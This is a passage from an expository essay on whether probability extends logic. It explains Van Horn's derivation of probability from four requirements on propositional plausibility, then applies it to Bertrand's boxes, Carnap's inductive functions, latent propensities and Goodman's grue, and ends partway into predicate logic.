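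Lazic suggests handling incomplete evidence, as in a murder case where nobody has found the body, by raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. This ratio measures how much better one explanation predicts the evidence than the other. With a power of 1/2, a ratio of 81 becomes 9. Belief functions would leave some belief uncommitted in such a case. Under Bayes' rule, the missing body would count as further evidence with its own likelihood ratio. Shrinking the ratio instead departs from Bayes' rule, so Cox's theorem can't justify it.

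## Van Horn's theorem of 2017: probabilities from propositional logic

Most versions of Cox's theorem assume that plausibilities are real numbers and that the functions F and S exist, premises that Shafer and Norton disputed. Van Horn's 2017 theorem assumes neither. It starts from four requirements, each of which preserves a property of logical consequence. It yields the product and sum rules, as Cox's theorem does, and also gives a definite number for every query and premise.

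### One function for every problem

There is only one relation of logical consequence, so whether X implies A depends only on the two formulas, not on whether they concern urns or illnesses. Van Horn requires plausibility to work the same way, with a single function that takes a query A and a satisfiable premise X and returns the value A | X. He suggests thinking of this function as a computer program whose only input is the text of the two formulas.

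Such a program has no information about what the symbols stand for. If s₁ to s₆ represent the faces of a die, the premise must include the statement that exactly one of them is true. If someone suspects that the die is loaded, the premise must include that too. Van Horn leaves open whether a formula can always capture "soft" relationships in background knowledge, where propositions merely tend to go together. The theorem assumes that everything relevant is already in the premise.

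This is a large part of Van Horn's answer to Halpern, whose reasoner gives twelve exclusive cases unequal weights. If a function's only input is "exactly one of these twelve symbols is true", nothing in that input can determine unequal weights. Van Horn blames much of the controversy over Cox's theorem on unstated disagreement about this point. As he reads them, Halpern allowed a different plausibility function for each problem, while Cox and Paris used one function with facts about the problem as an unwritten extra input.

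### The four requirements

Write A → B for "A implies B", which is false only when A is true and B is false, and A ↔ B for "A if and only if B", which is true when A and B have the same truth value. The requirements are:

- R1 (equivalence): if X and Y are logically equivalent, and A and B are equivalent given X, then A | X = B | Y.
- R2 (definitions): if the symbol s does not occur in A, X or E, then A | X = A | (s ↔ E) ∧ X.
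- R3 (unrelated information): if Y is satisfiable and has no symbol in common with A or X, then A | X = A | Y ∧ X.
- R4 (implication): if X implies A → B but not B → A, then A | X is less than B | X.

Logical consequence has the property behind R1 because replacing a premise or a conclusion by an equivalent formula never changes whether the conclusion follows.

R2 reflects the way mathematicians use abbreviations. Adding "s ↔ E" to a premise makes s a new name for E. This lets us prove things about s without changing what we can prove about the old symbols.

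R3 extends this to information on another subject. Learning that exactly one of three urns is black does not help prove that a coin landed heads. Y must be satisfiable because a contradiction implies every statement, including those about the coin.

R4 preserves the implication ordering, so "urn 1 is black" ranks below "urn 1 or urn 2 is black". It presupposes only a partial order on plausibility values, in which some pairs may be incomparable. The values could be numbers, words or anything else.

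Van Horn assumes an endless supply of symbols, which all problems share. Without this assumption, someone could try to avoid R2 and R3 by declaring that a problem can have only two symbols. Van Horn replies that such a limit would be artificial, because logic always allows people to define another symbol or to consider two unrelated subjects together.

Surace (2026) uses the same idea in a more recent derivation, *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles*. Surace treats every collection of statements as part of a larger one, and requires the rules for assigning values to depend only on logical structure, not on labels. These principles imply that the values of exclusive statements add, but they don't fix the individual values, which can even be negative or complex, like the quasi-probabilities physicists use in quantum theory. To obtain ordinary probabilities,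 Surace considers only assignments that remain acceptable when we restrict attention to some of the statements. Van Horn's R4 excludes negative values from the start, because it requires a contradiction to rank below every possible statement.

### Renaming and negation

R1 and R2 together imply that names don't matter. Clayton and Waddington had assumed this, and Jaynes had argued for it from equivalent states of knowledge, but here it has a short proof. Let t be a new symbol, and let A′ and X′ be the formulas A and X with t in place of s throughout. Then

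A | X = A | (t ↔ s) ∧ X, by R2, because t is new,

= A′ | (t ↔ s) ∧ X′, by R1, because s and t have the same truth value,

= A′ | (s ↔ t) ∧ X′, by R1,

= A′ | X′, by R2, because s now occurs only in its own definition.

We can also exchange two names by repeating this with spare symbols. With Laplace's urns, exchanging s₁ and s₂ gives s₁ | X = s₂ | X. By R4, s₂ | X is less than s₂ ∨ s₃ | X. "Urn 1 is black" is therefore less plausible than "one of the other two is black", a comparison we could not make from implication alone.

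The two symbols need not exclude each other. Given only "a or b", exchanging a and b shows that they are equally plausible, although both may be true.

A similar argument covers negation. If we define t as ¬s, replace s with ¬t everywhere, drop s, and rename t as s, then every s in the query and the premise becomes ¬s, and the plausibility stays the same. So if the premise is a tautology, a symbol and its negation are equally plausible.

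Unlike Norton's exchange of code books, negating the symbols one by one does not make *every* proposition as plausible as its negation. It turns "land and sea" into "not land and not sea", and "sea" into "not sea". The first still implies the second, so the implication ordering is unchanged.

### Reducing every premise to exclusive cases

Exchanging and negating symbols does not settle every comparison. For example, it could not compare "none of these" with a colour when the premise was that Keynes's book has at most one of the colours red, black and blue. Van Horn settles more comparisons by defining several symbols at once.

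Let r, k and b stand for red, black and blue, with the premise X that at most one of them is true. X is true in four truth assignments, and we can give each a name:

t₁ ↔ (r ∧ ¬k ∧ ¬b)

t₂ ↔ (¬r ∧ k ∧ ¬b)

t₃ ↔ (¬r ∧ ¬k ∧ b)

t₄ ↔ (¬r ∧ ¬k ∧ ¬b)

By R2, adding these definitions to the premise does not change the plausibility of r. Given the longer premise, r is equivalent to t₁, so by R1 we can replace r with t₁ as the query.

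The longer premise has seven symbols and is true in four truth assignments, one for each original case. The same four assignments, and no others, satisfy the statement "exactly one of t₁, t₂, t₃ and t₄ is true, and r ↔ t₁, k ↔ t₂ and b ↔ t₃", so R1 lets us use that statement as the premise instead. Now r, k and b are just abbreviations for t₁, t₂ and t₃, and R2 lets us remove them. This leaves the plausibility of t₁ given that exactly one of t₁ to t₄ is true. Exchanging t₁ and t₄ shows that "red" and "none of these" are equally plausible.

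The same steps work for any query and satisfiable premise. Suppose X is true in n truth assignments of the symbols in A and X, and A is also true in m of these. Name the n assignments t₁ to t_n, starting with the m favourable ones. A is then equivalent to "t₁ or t₂ or … or t_m". Each old symbol is equivalent to a list of the cases in which it is true, so we can rewrite the premise as "exactly one of t₁ to t_n is true" plus definitions of the old symbols, and then remove those definitions. Hence

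A | X = h(m, n),

where h(m, n) is the plausibility that the true symbol is among the first m of n when exactly one of the n is true.

The lists of exclusive cases are Clayton and Waddington's N-urns. Van Horn regarded reducing every query and premise to such a list as his most important innovation. This reduction relates problems that share no obvious symmetry. For example, if the premise is "a or b" and the query is a, then a is true in two of the three possible cases, so its plausibility is h(2, 3), the same as that of "urn 2 or urn 3 is black" in Laplace's problem.

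### Changing the vocabulary

The reduction also shows when two vocabularies must lead to the same plausibilities. Suppose two people describe a die with three faces. One uses the symbols s₁, s₂ and s₃ for "it shows one", "it shows two" and "it shows three". The other uses t₁, t₂ and t₃ for "it shows at most one", "at most two" and "at most three", and so writes "it shows two" as t₂ ∧ ¬t₁. The first person's premise is that exactly one symbol is true. The second person's is that t₁ implies t₂, t₂ implies t₃, and t₃ is true. Each premise allows three cases, one for each face, so both people assign the same plausibility to every proposition about the die. Without the second person's premise, the t symbols would allow eight cases, five of them impossible for a die.

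Two problems have the same answer whenever we can match their cases one to one, with favourable cases matched to favourable ones. Van Horn calls this invariance under change of variables. Given R1, this invariance is equivalent to R2, which he chose as the requirement because it is easier to explain and justify.

A further requirement, that the answer not depend on how finely a description divides the possibilities, would be too strong. *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* proves that any method of probabilistic inference that is fully independent of representation and ignores irrelevant information is essentially deduction.

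Keynes's example of a book of unknown color illustrates the difficulty. With the alternatives "red" and "not red", the plausibility of red is h(1, 2). Splitting "not red" into black and blue makes it h(1, 3), and splitting "red" into crimson and scarlet instead makes it h(2, 3). If splitting never changed the plausibility, these three values would be equal, and a black urn would be as plausible when one of three urns is black as when two are, which contradicts R4.

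Definitions avoid this because they never split a case. Once we know whether E is true, we know whether its new name s is true. So under R2 the plausibility of red stays at h(1, 2) on one premise and h(1, 3) on another. *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* recommends invariance under a restricted class of changes as a reasonable compromise, and R2 is a requirement of this kind.

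### From counts to a ratio

So far the plausibility could depend on m and n separately. R1 and R2 already imply that doubling both leaves it unchanged, because adding a symbol that the formulas do not mention splits every truth assignment into two. So h(1, 2) = h(2, 4), but nothing so far implies that h(1, 2) = h(3, 6).

R3 provides the connection. It justifies the step that Clayton and Waddington took when they combined an urn with an unrelated one. If the unrelated urn has k cases, then

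h(m, n) = h(km, kn).

If m/n and m′/n′ are the same fraction, then mn′ = m′n, and

h(m, n) = h(mn′, nn′) = h(m′n, n′n) = h(m′, n′).

The plausibility therefore depends only on the ratio m/n.

We can then order different ratios by giving them a common denominator, as with the N-urns. Given that exactly one of twelve symbols is true, "one of the first eight" implies "one of the first nine", but not the reverse, so by R4 the ratio 8/12 (2/3) ranks below 9/12 (3/4).

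Each plausibility thus corresponds to exactly one fraction, and the correspondence preserves order. If P(A | X) is the fraction that corresponds to A | X, then

P(A | X) = (number of truth assignments that make both A and X true) / (number that make X true).

This is Laplace's ratio of favourable to possible cases, so it obeys the product and sum rules, as ratios of counted cases always do. Several of the assumptions that critics disputed are now conclusions. Any two plausibilities are comparable. The plausibility of "not A" is a function of the plausibility of A, because 1 − x is a function of x. The function F exists and is multiplication. Every fraction from 0 to 1 occurs, so the values are dense. As with Cox's theorem, we can relabel the values, for example as odds, but the premise now determines which value each proposition gets.

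No probability is irrational, because every premise has finitely many cases. Surace also arrives at fractions, but for a different reason. The addition rule and the requirement that probabilities total 1 determine fractions but not irrational values. For example, suppose two exclusive statements have the probabilities 1/2 − √2/10 and 1/2 + √2/10, or about 0.36 and 0.64. Doubling only the √2 term in each changes them to about 0.22 and 0.78, but they still add up to 1, and all other sums still work. Surace allows that further conditions can restore irrational probabilities.

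### Consistency

Contradictory assumptions imply everything, so the theorem would be worthless if no function could meet all four requirements. Van Horn therefore had to show that such a function exists. The theorem can't show this, since its proof assumes it, but it does suggest a candidate, in which A | X is the share of the truth assignments making X true that also make A true. Counting unused symbols doesn't change this share, because each one doubles both the number of assignments that make X true and the number that make A and X true.

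This function satisfies R1 because equivalent formulas are true in the same cases. For R2, once we add the definition s ↔ E, each old case determines whether s is true, so the total number of cases and the number of favourable ones stay the same. For R3, suppose the unrelated formula Y is true in k truth assignments of its own symbols. Combining Y with X multiplies both numbers by k, so k cancels in the ratio. For R4, if X implies A → B but not B → A, then B is true in every case where A is and in at least one more, so B has the larger share.

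### Rivals that meet three of the requirements

None of the four requirements is redundant, because for each one there is a function that violates it but satisfies the other three. These functions show what each requirement contributes.

Without R1, plausibility could depend on wording. Suppose a query's plausibility consists of the usual share and the query's length, with lengths compared only when two shares are equal. Definitions and unrelated information change neither part, and the implication ordering still holds because shares are compared first. But "urn 1 is black" and "it is not the case that urn 1 is not black" have different plausibilities.

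Without R2, the symbols could start with some other probability, such as 0.3. Suppose each symbol is true with that probability, independently of the others, and everything else is calculated by the ordinary rules. R1 holds because the probability of a formula depends only on the cases in which it is true, R3 because the symbols are independent, and R4 because every case has a positive probability. The resulting function even satisfies the product and sum rules for every premise.

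Defining s as another name for a changes the probability of a from 0.3 to about 0.16. After the definition, a and s are either both true, with weight 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or both false, with weight 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the probability of a is 0.09/0.58. If s is a name for "not a" instead, the two remaining cases each have weight 0.21, and the probability of a rises to 1/2.

To find which starting probability p would survive a second name for a, we can solve

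p²/(p² + (1 − p)²) = p.

The solutions are 0, 1/2 and 1, and R4 excludes 0 and 1. So if the symbols are independent and have equal probabilities, the requirement about abbreviations forces each probability to be 1/2. All truth assignments then have equal weight, whereas Laplace had to assume equally possible cases in his definition of probability.

Learning "s if and only if a" can be real evidence, which might seem to count against R2. If a and s are both rare events, learning that they occur together or not at all makes it more likely that neither occurs, in line with the figure of 0.16. R2 is consistent with this because it applies only to a symbol s about which the premise contains nothing else. A function whose only input is text must treat "s ↔ a" the same way whether it is a definition or a discovery, so anyone who thinks s is rare has to include the reasons in the premise. R2 is hard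 to reject for such a function, but it would be a bad rule for a person with unstated opinions about s.

Without R3, the value could include both the ratio m/n and the odd part of n, which is the number left after dividing n by 2 as often as possible. Adding unused symbols or definitions does not change the odd part. All queries with the same premise have the same odd part, so we can order values with equal odd parts by their ratios and treat values with different odd parts as incomparable. But if we take a premise about a coin and add the unrelated fact that exactly one of three urns is black, n goes from 2 to 6 and its odd part from 1 to 3. This changes the plausibility of heads, even though the ratio is still 1/2.

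A plausibility expressed as a single number can have the same fault. One example is m/n raised to the power of the odd part of n. The plausibility of heads is then 1/2 with no urns, (1/2)³ = 1/8 when exactly one of three urns is black, and 1/2 again when there are four urns. Nobody would want to reason like this, but R1, R2 and R4 permit it.

Principles like R3 also exclude methods that people have seriously proposed. *The Irrelevant Information Principle for Collective Probabilistic Reasoning* discusses a related principle for inference processes, which are methods of choosing probabilities when the available information does not determine them. Maximum entropy satisfies this principle, but very few other inference processes do. R3 itself rules out the function favoured by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which links propositions about different individuals even when the premise does not.

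Without R4, any function of the ratio is acceptable. It could return the same value for everything, or use Norton's scale of Low and High. The simplest useful example is the three-valued scale, with its single value for everything undecided. It satisfies R1, R2 and R3 because logical consequence has the corresponding properties, but it violates R4. If the premise is that s₁ implies s₂, s₂ implies s₃, and s₃ implies s₄, all four symbols are undecided, so the scale gives them the same value, while R4 requires four different values. Since a chain of implications can have any length, no finite scale, including the doctor's seven degrees of confidence, satisfies R4.

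Sets of probability distributions are a harder case. Suppose a reasoner's set contains every distribution that gives each possible case a positive probability. The probabilities of "urn 1 is black" and "urn 1 or urn 2 is black" then have the same range, everything between 0 and 1. Yet every distribution in the set makes the second proposition more probable, so the reasoner can consistently rank it higher. R4 still fails, because it requires the two propositions to have different values, and their ranges are equal. The theorem thus assumes that each query and premise has a value of its own, and that comparing propositions means comparing their values. This assumption is much weaker than assuming real numbers, but a defender of such sets has a reason to reject it.

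A reader of *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* raised another objection to R4, that it gives every logically possible world a probability above zero, which the reader called "a pretty strong assumption". Van Horn replied that plausibility depends on the information in the premise, and if the premise does not rule out a world, it gives no basis for certainty that the world is impossible. This seems right for a finite list of cases, because a reasoner who assigns zero to a case is treating it as refuted and should be able to add the refutation to the premise.

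### Bertrand's boxes

Joseph Bertrand's 1889 book, which contains the chord problem, also has a puzzle about three boxes that look alike. Bayesian Spectacles' *Literal and Liberal Translations of Bertrand’s Box Paradox* gives the original text in English. Each box has two drawers with a coin in each. One box has two gold coins, one has two silver coins, and one has a coin of each metal. Bertrand first asked for the probability that a chosen box is the mixed one, which is 1/3. Then someone opens one of its drawers. Whichever metal appears, only two boxes remain possible, so the probability seems to rise to 1/2. But if it would rise to 1/2 whichever metal appeared, there was no need to open the drawer.

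Bertrand answered that the two remaining cases are not equally probable. He imagined three hundred boxes, a hundred of each kind, with one drawer open in each. The boxes with two gold coins show a hundred gold coins, and the mixed boxes are likely to add fewer than a hundred. So if a drawer shows gold, it is better to bet that the other coin is gold too. Bertrand concluded only that the probability is greater than 1/2, and Borel later gave the exact value. Three drawers contain gold, and two of them belong to the box with two gold coins, so the probability is 2/3.

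Van Horn gets the same result without deciding in advance what to count as equally possible. Put the boxes in a row, and suppose that someone opens the first drawer of the second box and finds gold. One symbol for each drawer can record whether its coin is gold. The premise, that there is one box of each kind and that this drawer contains gold, leaves six cases:

| First box | Second box | Third box | Other coin in the second box |
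|---|---|---|---|
| gold, gold | gold, silver | silver, silver | silver |
| silver, silver | gold, silver | gold, gold | silver |
| gold, silver | gold, gold | silver, silver | gold |
| silver, gold | gold, gold | silver, silver | gold |
| silver, silver | gold, gold | gold, silver | gold |
| silver, silver | gold, gold | silver, gold | gold |

The other coin is gold in four of the six cases, so the probability that it is gold is 2/3. The second box is the mixed one in the remaining two cases, so the probability that it is mixed is 1/3, the same as before anyone opened a drawer.

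The faulty answer of 1/2 comes from considering the second box alone. If all we knew was that each of its drawers contains gold or silver, two cases would remain after we found gold in the first drawer, and 1/2 would be correct. But R3 requires us to include the other boxes, because the statement that there is one box of each kind links their contents to those of the second box. If the second box has two gold coins, the mixed box may be first or third and may have its gold coin in either drawer, which makes four cases. If the second box is the mixed one, its gold coin must be in the first drawer and the other two boxes can be in either order, which makes two cases.

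For Van Horn, two cases are "equally possible" if we have no further information that would split them into different numbers of cases. More information can also restore the balance. If we learn that whoever filled the boxes always put the mixed box's gold coin in its first drawer, the fourth and sixth rows of the table disappear. Two of the remaining four cases are then favourable, so the probability that the other coin is gold is 1/2.

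## Whether counting truth assignments allows learning from experience

Finding a gold coin in one of Bertrand's drawers changes the probability of gold in the next because the premise connects the contents of the drawers. Reports of observations usually contain no such connection. Let x₁ stand for "raven 1 is black", x₂ for "raven 2 is black", and so on, and suppose the premise is only that the first thousand ravens are black. Two truth assignments for the first 1,001 symbols fit this premise, one in which raven 1,001 is black and one in which it is not. The probability that it is black is therefore 1/2, as it was before anyone had seen a raven and as it would be if the first thousand had been white.

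Carnap made this objection in *On Inductive Logic* in 1945, using an example with a hundred observed individuals, and repeated it in his 1950 book *Logical Foundations of Probability*. His state-descriptions specify which properties every individual has, so each corresponds to a truth assignment. He later called the function that gives all state-descriptions equal weight c†. He wrote that anyone who adopted it would be following the principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". Carnap thought Wittgenstein had proposed the same function in the *Tractatus* without examining its consequences. Van Horn's theorem also singles out this function, so the theorem might seem to prove that nobody can learn from experience.

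### Carnap's c* and the parameter λ

Carnap preferred a function called c*. It gives equal weight to every statistical description, which states how many individuals there are of each kind, and then divides that weight equally among the state-descriptions that fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* works through a language with one property and four individuals. For four ravens, the two functions give these weights:

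| Number of black ravens | State-descriptions | Weight of each under c† | Weight of each under c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

If the first three ravens are black, two state-descriptions remain. Under c*, the one with four black ravens has weight 1/5 and the one with a white fourth raven has weight 1/20, so the fourth is black with probability 4/5. After a thousand black ravens, the next is black with probability 1001/1002.

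More generally, suppose s₁ of s observed individuals have a certain property. Let k be the number of narrowest kinds that the language can distinguish, and w the number of those kinds that the property covers. Then c* gives the next individual the property with probability

(s₁ + w)/(s + k).

With one property in the language, w is 1 and k is 2, and the formula becomes Laplace's rule of succession, (s₁ + 1)/(s + 2). Carnap pointed out that Laplace's rule leads to contradictions if people apply it to every property. In a language with the properties "black" and "large", each raven belongs to exactly one of four kinds, but Laplace's rule initially gives each kind a probability of 1/2. Under c*, each kind starts at 1/4.

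This correction makes c* depend on the vocabulary. After three black ravens, the probability that the next is black is 4/5 if "black" is the only property in the language. If the language also contains "large", two of the four possible kinds of raven are black, and the probability is (3 + 2)/(3 + 4) = 5/7, even if nobody has recorded the size of any raven. Counting truth assignments doesn't have this fault, because an unused symbol doubles every count and leaves the ratios unchanged.

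In 1952 Carnap went on to a whole family of functions with a parameter λ:

(s₁ + λ × w/k)/(s + λ).

λ works like a number of imaginary earlier observations, and it controls how quickly the real ones outweigh the initial value w/k. With one property, λ = 2 gives c*. After three black ravens, the next is black with probability 4/5 if λ is 2, but only 13/23, or about 0.57, if λ is 20. As λ grows, the function approaches c†. With λ = 0, the probability equals the observed frequency, which Carnap found hard to accept because three black ravens would make the next one certain to be black.

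Carnap saw compelling reasons to treat individuals alike, so that it matters how many ravens are black but not which ones. But c† treats them alike too. He could not defend equal weights for statistical descriptions in the same way, because these descriptions differ conspicuously in their logical features. For example, "four are black" fits one state-description and "two are black" fits six. Carnap therefore thought c* could be justified only by its consequences, and he never claimed it was the only adequate function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also noted that for any two inductive methods there are possible worlds in which the first does better. In 1952 he compared changing one's method to changing a saw or a car, although he later wanted a more principled basis for the choice.

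### The missing premise

Van Horn replies that Carnap left information out of the premise. If the premise contains only reports of observations, the plausibility function's input is a list of unrelated symbols. That input would be the same if x₂ stood for "it is raining in Lima", and seeing a black raven is no reason to expect rain there. R3, the requirement about unrelated information, therefore gives the right result for this premise.

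To learn about one raven from another, we have to include a connection. Van Horn uses a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the premise links to the observed ones. In this case it is the propensity of ravens to be black. In the smallest useful example, there are two ravens, each black or white, and the premise has these parts:

- Exactly one of h₀, h₁ and h₂ is true, meaning that the propensity is 0, 1/2 or 1.
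- Each raven is in exactly one of two hidden states.
- If the propensity is 0, a raven is white in both states. If it is 1/2, a raven is black in the first state and white in the second. If it is 1, a raven is black in both.

The propensity and the hidden states determine the colours, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 truth assignments:

| Propensity | Both black | Only the first black | Only the second black | Both white |
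|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The first raven is black in 6 of the 12 cases, and the second is also black in 5 of those 6. So seeing one black raven raises the probability that the next is black from 1/2 to 5/6. It also raises the probability that the propensity is 1 from 4/12 to 4/6.

We can make the propensity finer by allowing the K + 1 values 0, 1/K, 2/K, …, 1 and giving each raven K hidden states. With propensity k/K, a raven is black in k of its states. Both ravens are then black in k² of the K² combinations of states, and the first is black in k × K of them. Adding these numbers over all values of k gives K(K + 1)(2K + 1)/6 cases in which both are black and K²(K + 1)/2 in which the first is. The probability that the second is black, given that the first is, is therefore

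(2K + 1)/(3K).

This is 5/6 for K = 2 and 0.7 for K = 10, and it tends to 2/3 as K grows, the value that Laplace's rule and c* give after one black raven. The probabilities after longer runs also approach those given by c*, so after a thousand black ravens the limit is again 1001/1002.

Van Horn thus recovers Carnap's preferred function while still giving every truth assignment equal weight. The construction also shows that Carnap's supposedly absurd result is correct when the propensity is known to be exactly 1/2. If a coin is known to be fair, a thousand heads should leave the probability of another at 1/2. Van Horn quotes Jaynes's view that Carnap was looking for one general inductive rule, when different rules correspond to different prior information.

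### Choosing a premise instead of a prior

Hidden states can produce any distribution with rational probabilities. To give Laplace's three urns probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of being the black one, we can take as a premise that exactly one of four hidden states holds, and that the black urn is urn 1 in the first two states, urn 2 in the third and urn 3 in the fourth. For a continuous propensity, Van Horn transforms a uniform latent variable into any desired continuous distribution. We therefore still have to make Carnap's choice of λ, now by choosing a premise.

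The theorem therefore does not settle the dispute between Ramsey and Jaynes over whether people with the same evidence may disagree. Two people with different rational-valued priors can both satisfy R1 to R4 by starting from different premises. A defender can answer that the two people now have to state what they disagree about, and that a theory of logic is not meant to tell people what they know.

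That is an improvement on an unexplained prior, provided the premises express information, but it isn't clear that they do. Nobody has discovered that ravens have two hidden states, and the premise about those states doesn't rule out any combination of colours for the two ravens. Its only effect is to make "both black" true in five cases and "only the first black" true in one, and someone who wanted the answer 5/6 could have written it for that purpose.

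A latent variable sometimes describes a real cause. The random-worlds method, which *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* examines, counts possible worlds in a richer language and has the same difficulty with learning. If 90 per cent of the birds in a sample fly, the method still gives a bird outside the sample a probability of 1/2 of flying. The paper suggests that a better representation might reflect the way individuals acquire their properties. An animal's height, for example, may be evidence about its genes and so about other animals. Shared genes are a good reason to connect the ravens, but they don't justify treating every propensity as equally probable.

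We also have to decide which individuals to connect. A variant of the method called random propensities allows learning from samples, but it also generalizes where it shouldn't. Given "all giraffes are tall", it implies that almost everything is tall. The 12-case example has the same fault when applied to a giraffe and a mouse. If they share a propensity to be tall, learning that the giraffe is tall raises the probability that the mouse is tall to 5/6. If each has its own propensity, there are 36 cases, and the probability for the mouse stays at 1/2.

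Someone unsure which is right could add a symbol g for "the two propensities must be equal" and leave it undecided. There are 12 cases with g true and 36 with g false, so if the giraffe is tall, the probability that the mouse is tall is (5 + 9)/(6 + 18) = 7/12. If the mouse is tall too, the probability of g rises from 1/4 to 5/14. They can therefore learn how far one kind of animal is a guide to another. But g started at 1/4 only because separate propensities can be combined in three times as many ways, and whoever wrote the premise may not have intended that starting value.

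The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a related problem in 1955 with invented predicates such as "grue". We could, for example, call a raven "blite" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is black, or if nobody does and it is white. Every black raven examined so far is also blite. Suppose raven 1 has been examined and raven 2 won't be examined before 2030. If our premise is that ravens have a propensity to be black, the second raven is black with probability 5/6. If our premise is that they have a propensity to be blite, the second raven is *white* with probability 5/6. The two premises have the same form, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the first. Carnap treated this as a choice of language, and for Van Horn it becomes a choice of premise.

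This counts against Costa's claim that learning from experience needs only consistency. R1 to R4 are consistency requirements, and they rule out learning when the premise contains only observations of separate individuals. The assumption that individuals share a propensity is a modest form of the assumption that nature is uniform, and it has to come from something other than these requirements.

### Whether a definition can be evidence

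The choice of words also raises a difficulty for R2. As with the colours of Keynes's book, splitting "not white" into red and blue lowers the probability of white from 1/2 to 1/3. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* describes this as a serious problem, because the split seems only to define an old notion in new terms.

Van Horn based R2 on the fact that an abbreviation doesn't change what follows in the old vocabulary. Splitting "not white" doesn't change what follows in the old vocabulary either, since it leaves open whether the object is white. But a rule that kept plausibilities fixed under every such split would violate R4.

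So Van Horn's stated reason for R2 supports a stronger principle that he has to reject. A better reason is that we can always replace an abbreviation with the longer formula, so it adds no new propositions. We can't replace "blue" this way, because no statement about white alone means the same thing. R2 therefore seems safe for true abbreviations.

R2 protects only the old symbols, though. Suppose we know only that an object may be colourful. If "colourful" is an undefined symbol, it has probability 1/2. If we then define it as "red or blue or green", and treat these as three unrelated symbols, "colourful" is true in seven of the eight cases and has probability 7/8. *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* obtains these numbers with maximum entropy. R2 keeps the probability of red at 1/2 throughout, but the definition has changed the probability of "colourful", as evidence would.

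A defender would say that the bare symbol had no meaning until the definition gave it one, and that people who already understood the word should have included its meaning from the start. If the object has at most one of these colours, they should have included that too, which would change 7/8 to 3/4. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but there may be no final list of relevant facts, as with life around Sirius.

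Some answers don't depend on the vocabulary. In another example, an individual called Opus may or may not be a bird, and about half of all birds fly. One language has the terms "bird" and "flies", and the other has "bird" and "flying bird". If we count cases for Opus alone, the first language allows four, and Opus is a bird in two of them. The second allows three, because a flying bird must be a bird, and Opus is a bird in two of those. The probability that Opus is a bird is therefore 1/2 in the first language and 2/3 in the second. But if we learn that Opus is a bird, the probability that it flies is 1/2 in both. The second language can't express whether a non-bird flies, which affects the probability that Opus is a bird but not the probability that it flies if it is one.

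### Knowledge that comes in degrees

Some background knowledge is hard to put into a formula. For example, someone who sees a block that looks white but might be some other light colour might believe to degree 0.9 that it is white. This belief concerns the weights of all the possible worlds together, so it isn't true in some worlds and false in others, as an ordinary proposition is. *Generating New Beliefs From Old* (2013) extends the random-worlds method to accept such degrees of belief directly.

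We can try to express the belief with hidden states instead. Let exactly one of ten states hold, and let the block be white in the first nine and not in the tenth. If the premise contains nothing else, white has probability 9/10. But if we add to the premise that the block is exactly one of white, red and blue, it is white in nine cases, red in one and blue in one, so the probability of white is 9/11, or about 0.82. To get 0.9 back, we would need 19 hidden states, with the block white in 18 of them.

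The ten-state formula therefore works as evidence that favours white over each alternative by nine to one, and the rules combine it with everything else in the premise. That is appropriate if the person knows how reliable such sightings are, but not if 0.9 is a judgement that already takes everything into account. In that case the person has to choose the number of states to produce 0.9, and the formula doesn't explain why that is the right answer.

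Formulas of this kind also become very long. For a thousand ravens and 101 possible propensities, Van Horn's construction needs 1,000 × 100 × 101, or about ten million, statements linking propensities and hidden states to colours, although a statistician can describe the same prior in one line. In the discussion of *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, one reader argued that for ten ravens and ten crows, each black or white, a prior over possible worlds is enough and would be rather small. It would cover 2²⁰ worlds, or about a million. Another reader objected that switching to a new small prior for each problem isn't the universal method that strong Bayesians promise. A prior over a huge number of cases can have a short description, as a uniform prior does, but somebody still has to choose the prior.

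In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, Davis (2013) similarly complains that Cox's theorem and others like it prove that some probabilistic model exists but not that a useful one does. For Van Horn's theorem, the complaint applies to choosing the premise, which takes most of the effort.

### Possibilities that the premise leaves open

Carnap required all his functions to satisfy regularity, which, like R4, gives every open case a positive probability. This helps with learning because Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's old probability, so it can never raise a probability of zero.

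If the premise excludes every propensity except 0 and 1, then K is 1 and the formula (2K + 1)/(3K) gives 1, so a single black raven makes it certain that the next will be black. If the next one is white, the observations contradict the premise, and by Van Horn's convention every proposition then has probability 1. The only remedy is to change the premise, and the theorem gives no rule for doing that.

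Continuous propensities are a harder case for R4. With K + 1 equally probable values, the probability that the propensity is exactly 1 starts at 1/(K + 1), which is positive for every K but tends to zero as K grows. In the limit that reproduces c* exactly, every precise value of the propensity has probability zero, although the premise excludes none of them. Van Horn defends R4 by arguing that the premise gives no basis for such a zero. This defence is weaker here because the premise treats infinitely many values alike, so a probability of zero no longer means that the reasoner considers the value impossible. Van Horn can reply that R4 applies to finite formulas and that the continuous distribution is only their limit, but then R4 holds for every approximation while failing for the distribution they approximate.

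## Quantifiers, infinite domains and other logics

Whether probability extends logic depends partly on which logic one means. Van Horn's theorem covers only propositional logic with finite formulas, so it doesn't cover a continuous propensity. Propositional logic also can't generalise about individuals. Mathematics and science mostly use predicate logic, where the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃) range over individuals, and expressions such as father(y, x) state relations between them.

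### Statements about several individuals

*Probability theory does not extend logic*, David Chapman's essay on Meaningness, argues that Cox's theorem concerns only propositional logic, which is too weak to be what people usually mean by "logic". Propositional logic ignores the internal structure of simple statements. Let a stand for "all men are mortal", b for "Socrates is a man" and c for "Socrates is mortal". Propositional logic doesn't connect these symbols, so counting truth assignments gives c a probability of 1/2 given a and b, even though c follows from a and b in predicate logic.

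The gap widens when a statement combines quantifiers. Chapman's example is "every vertebrate has a father":

∀x (vertebrate(x) → ∃y father(y, x)).

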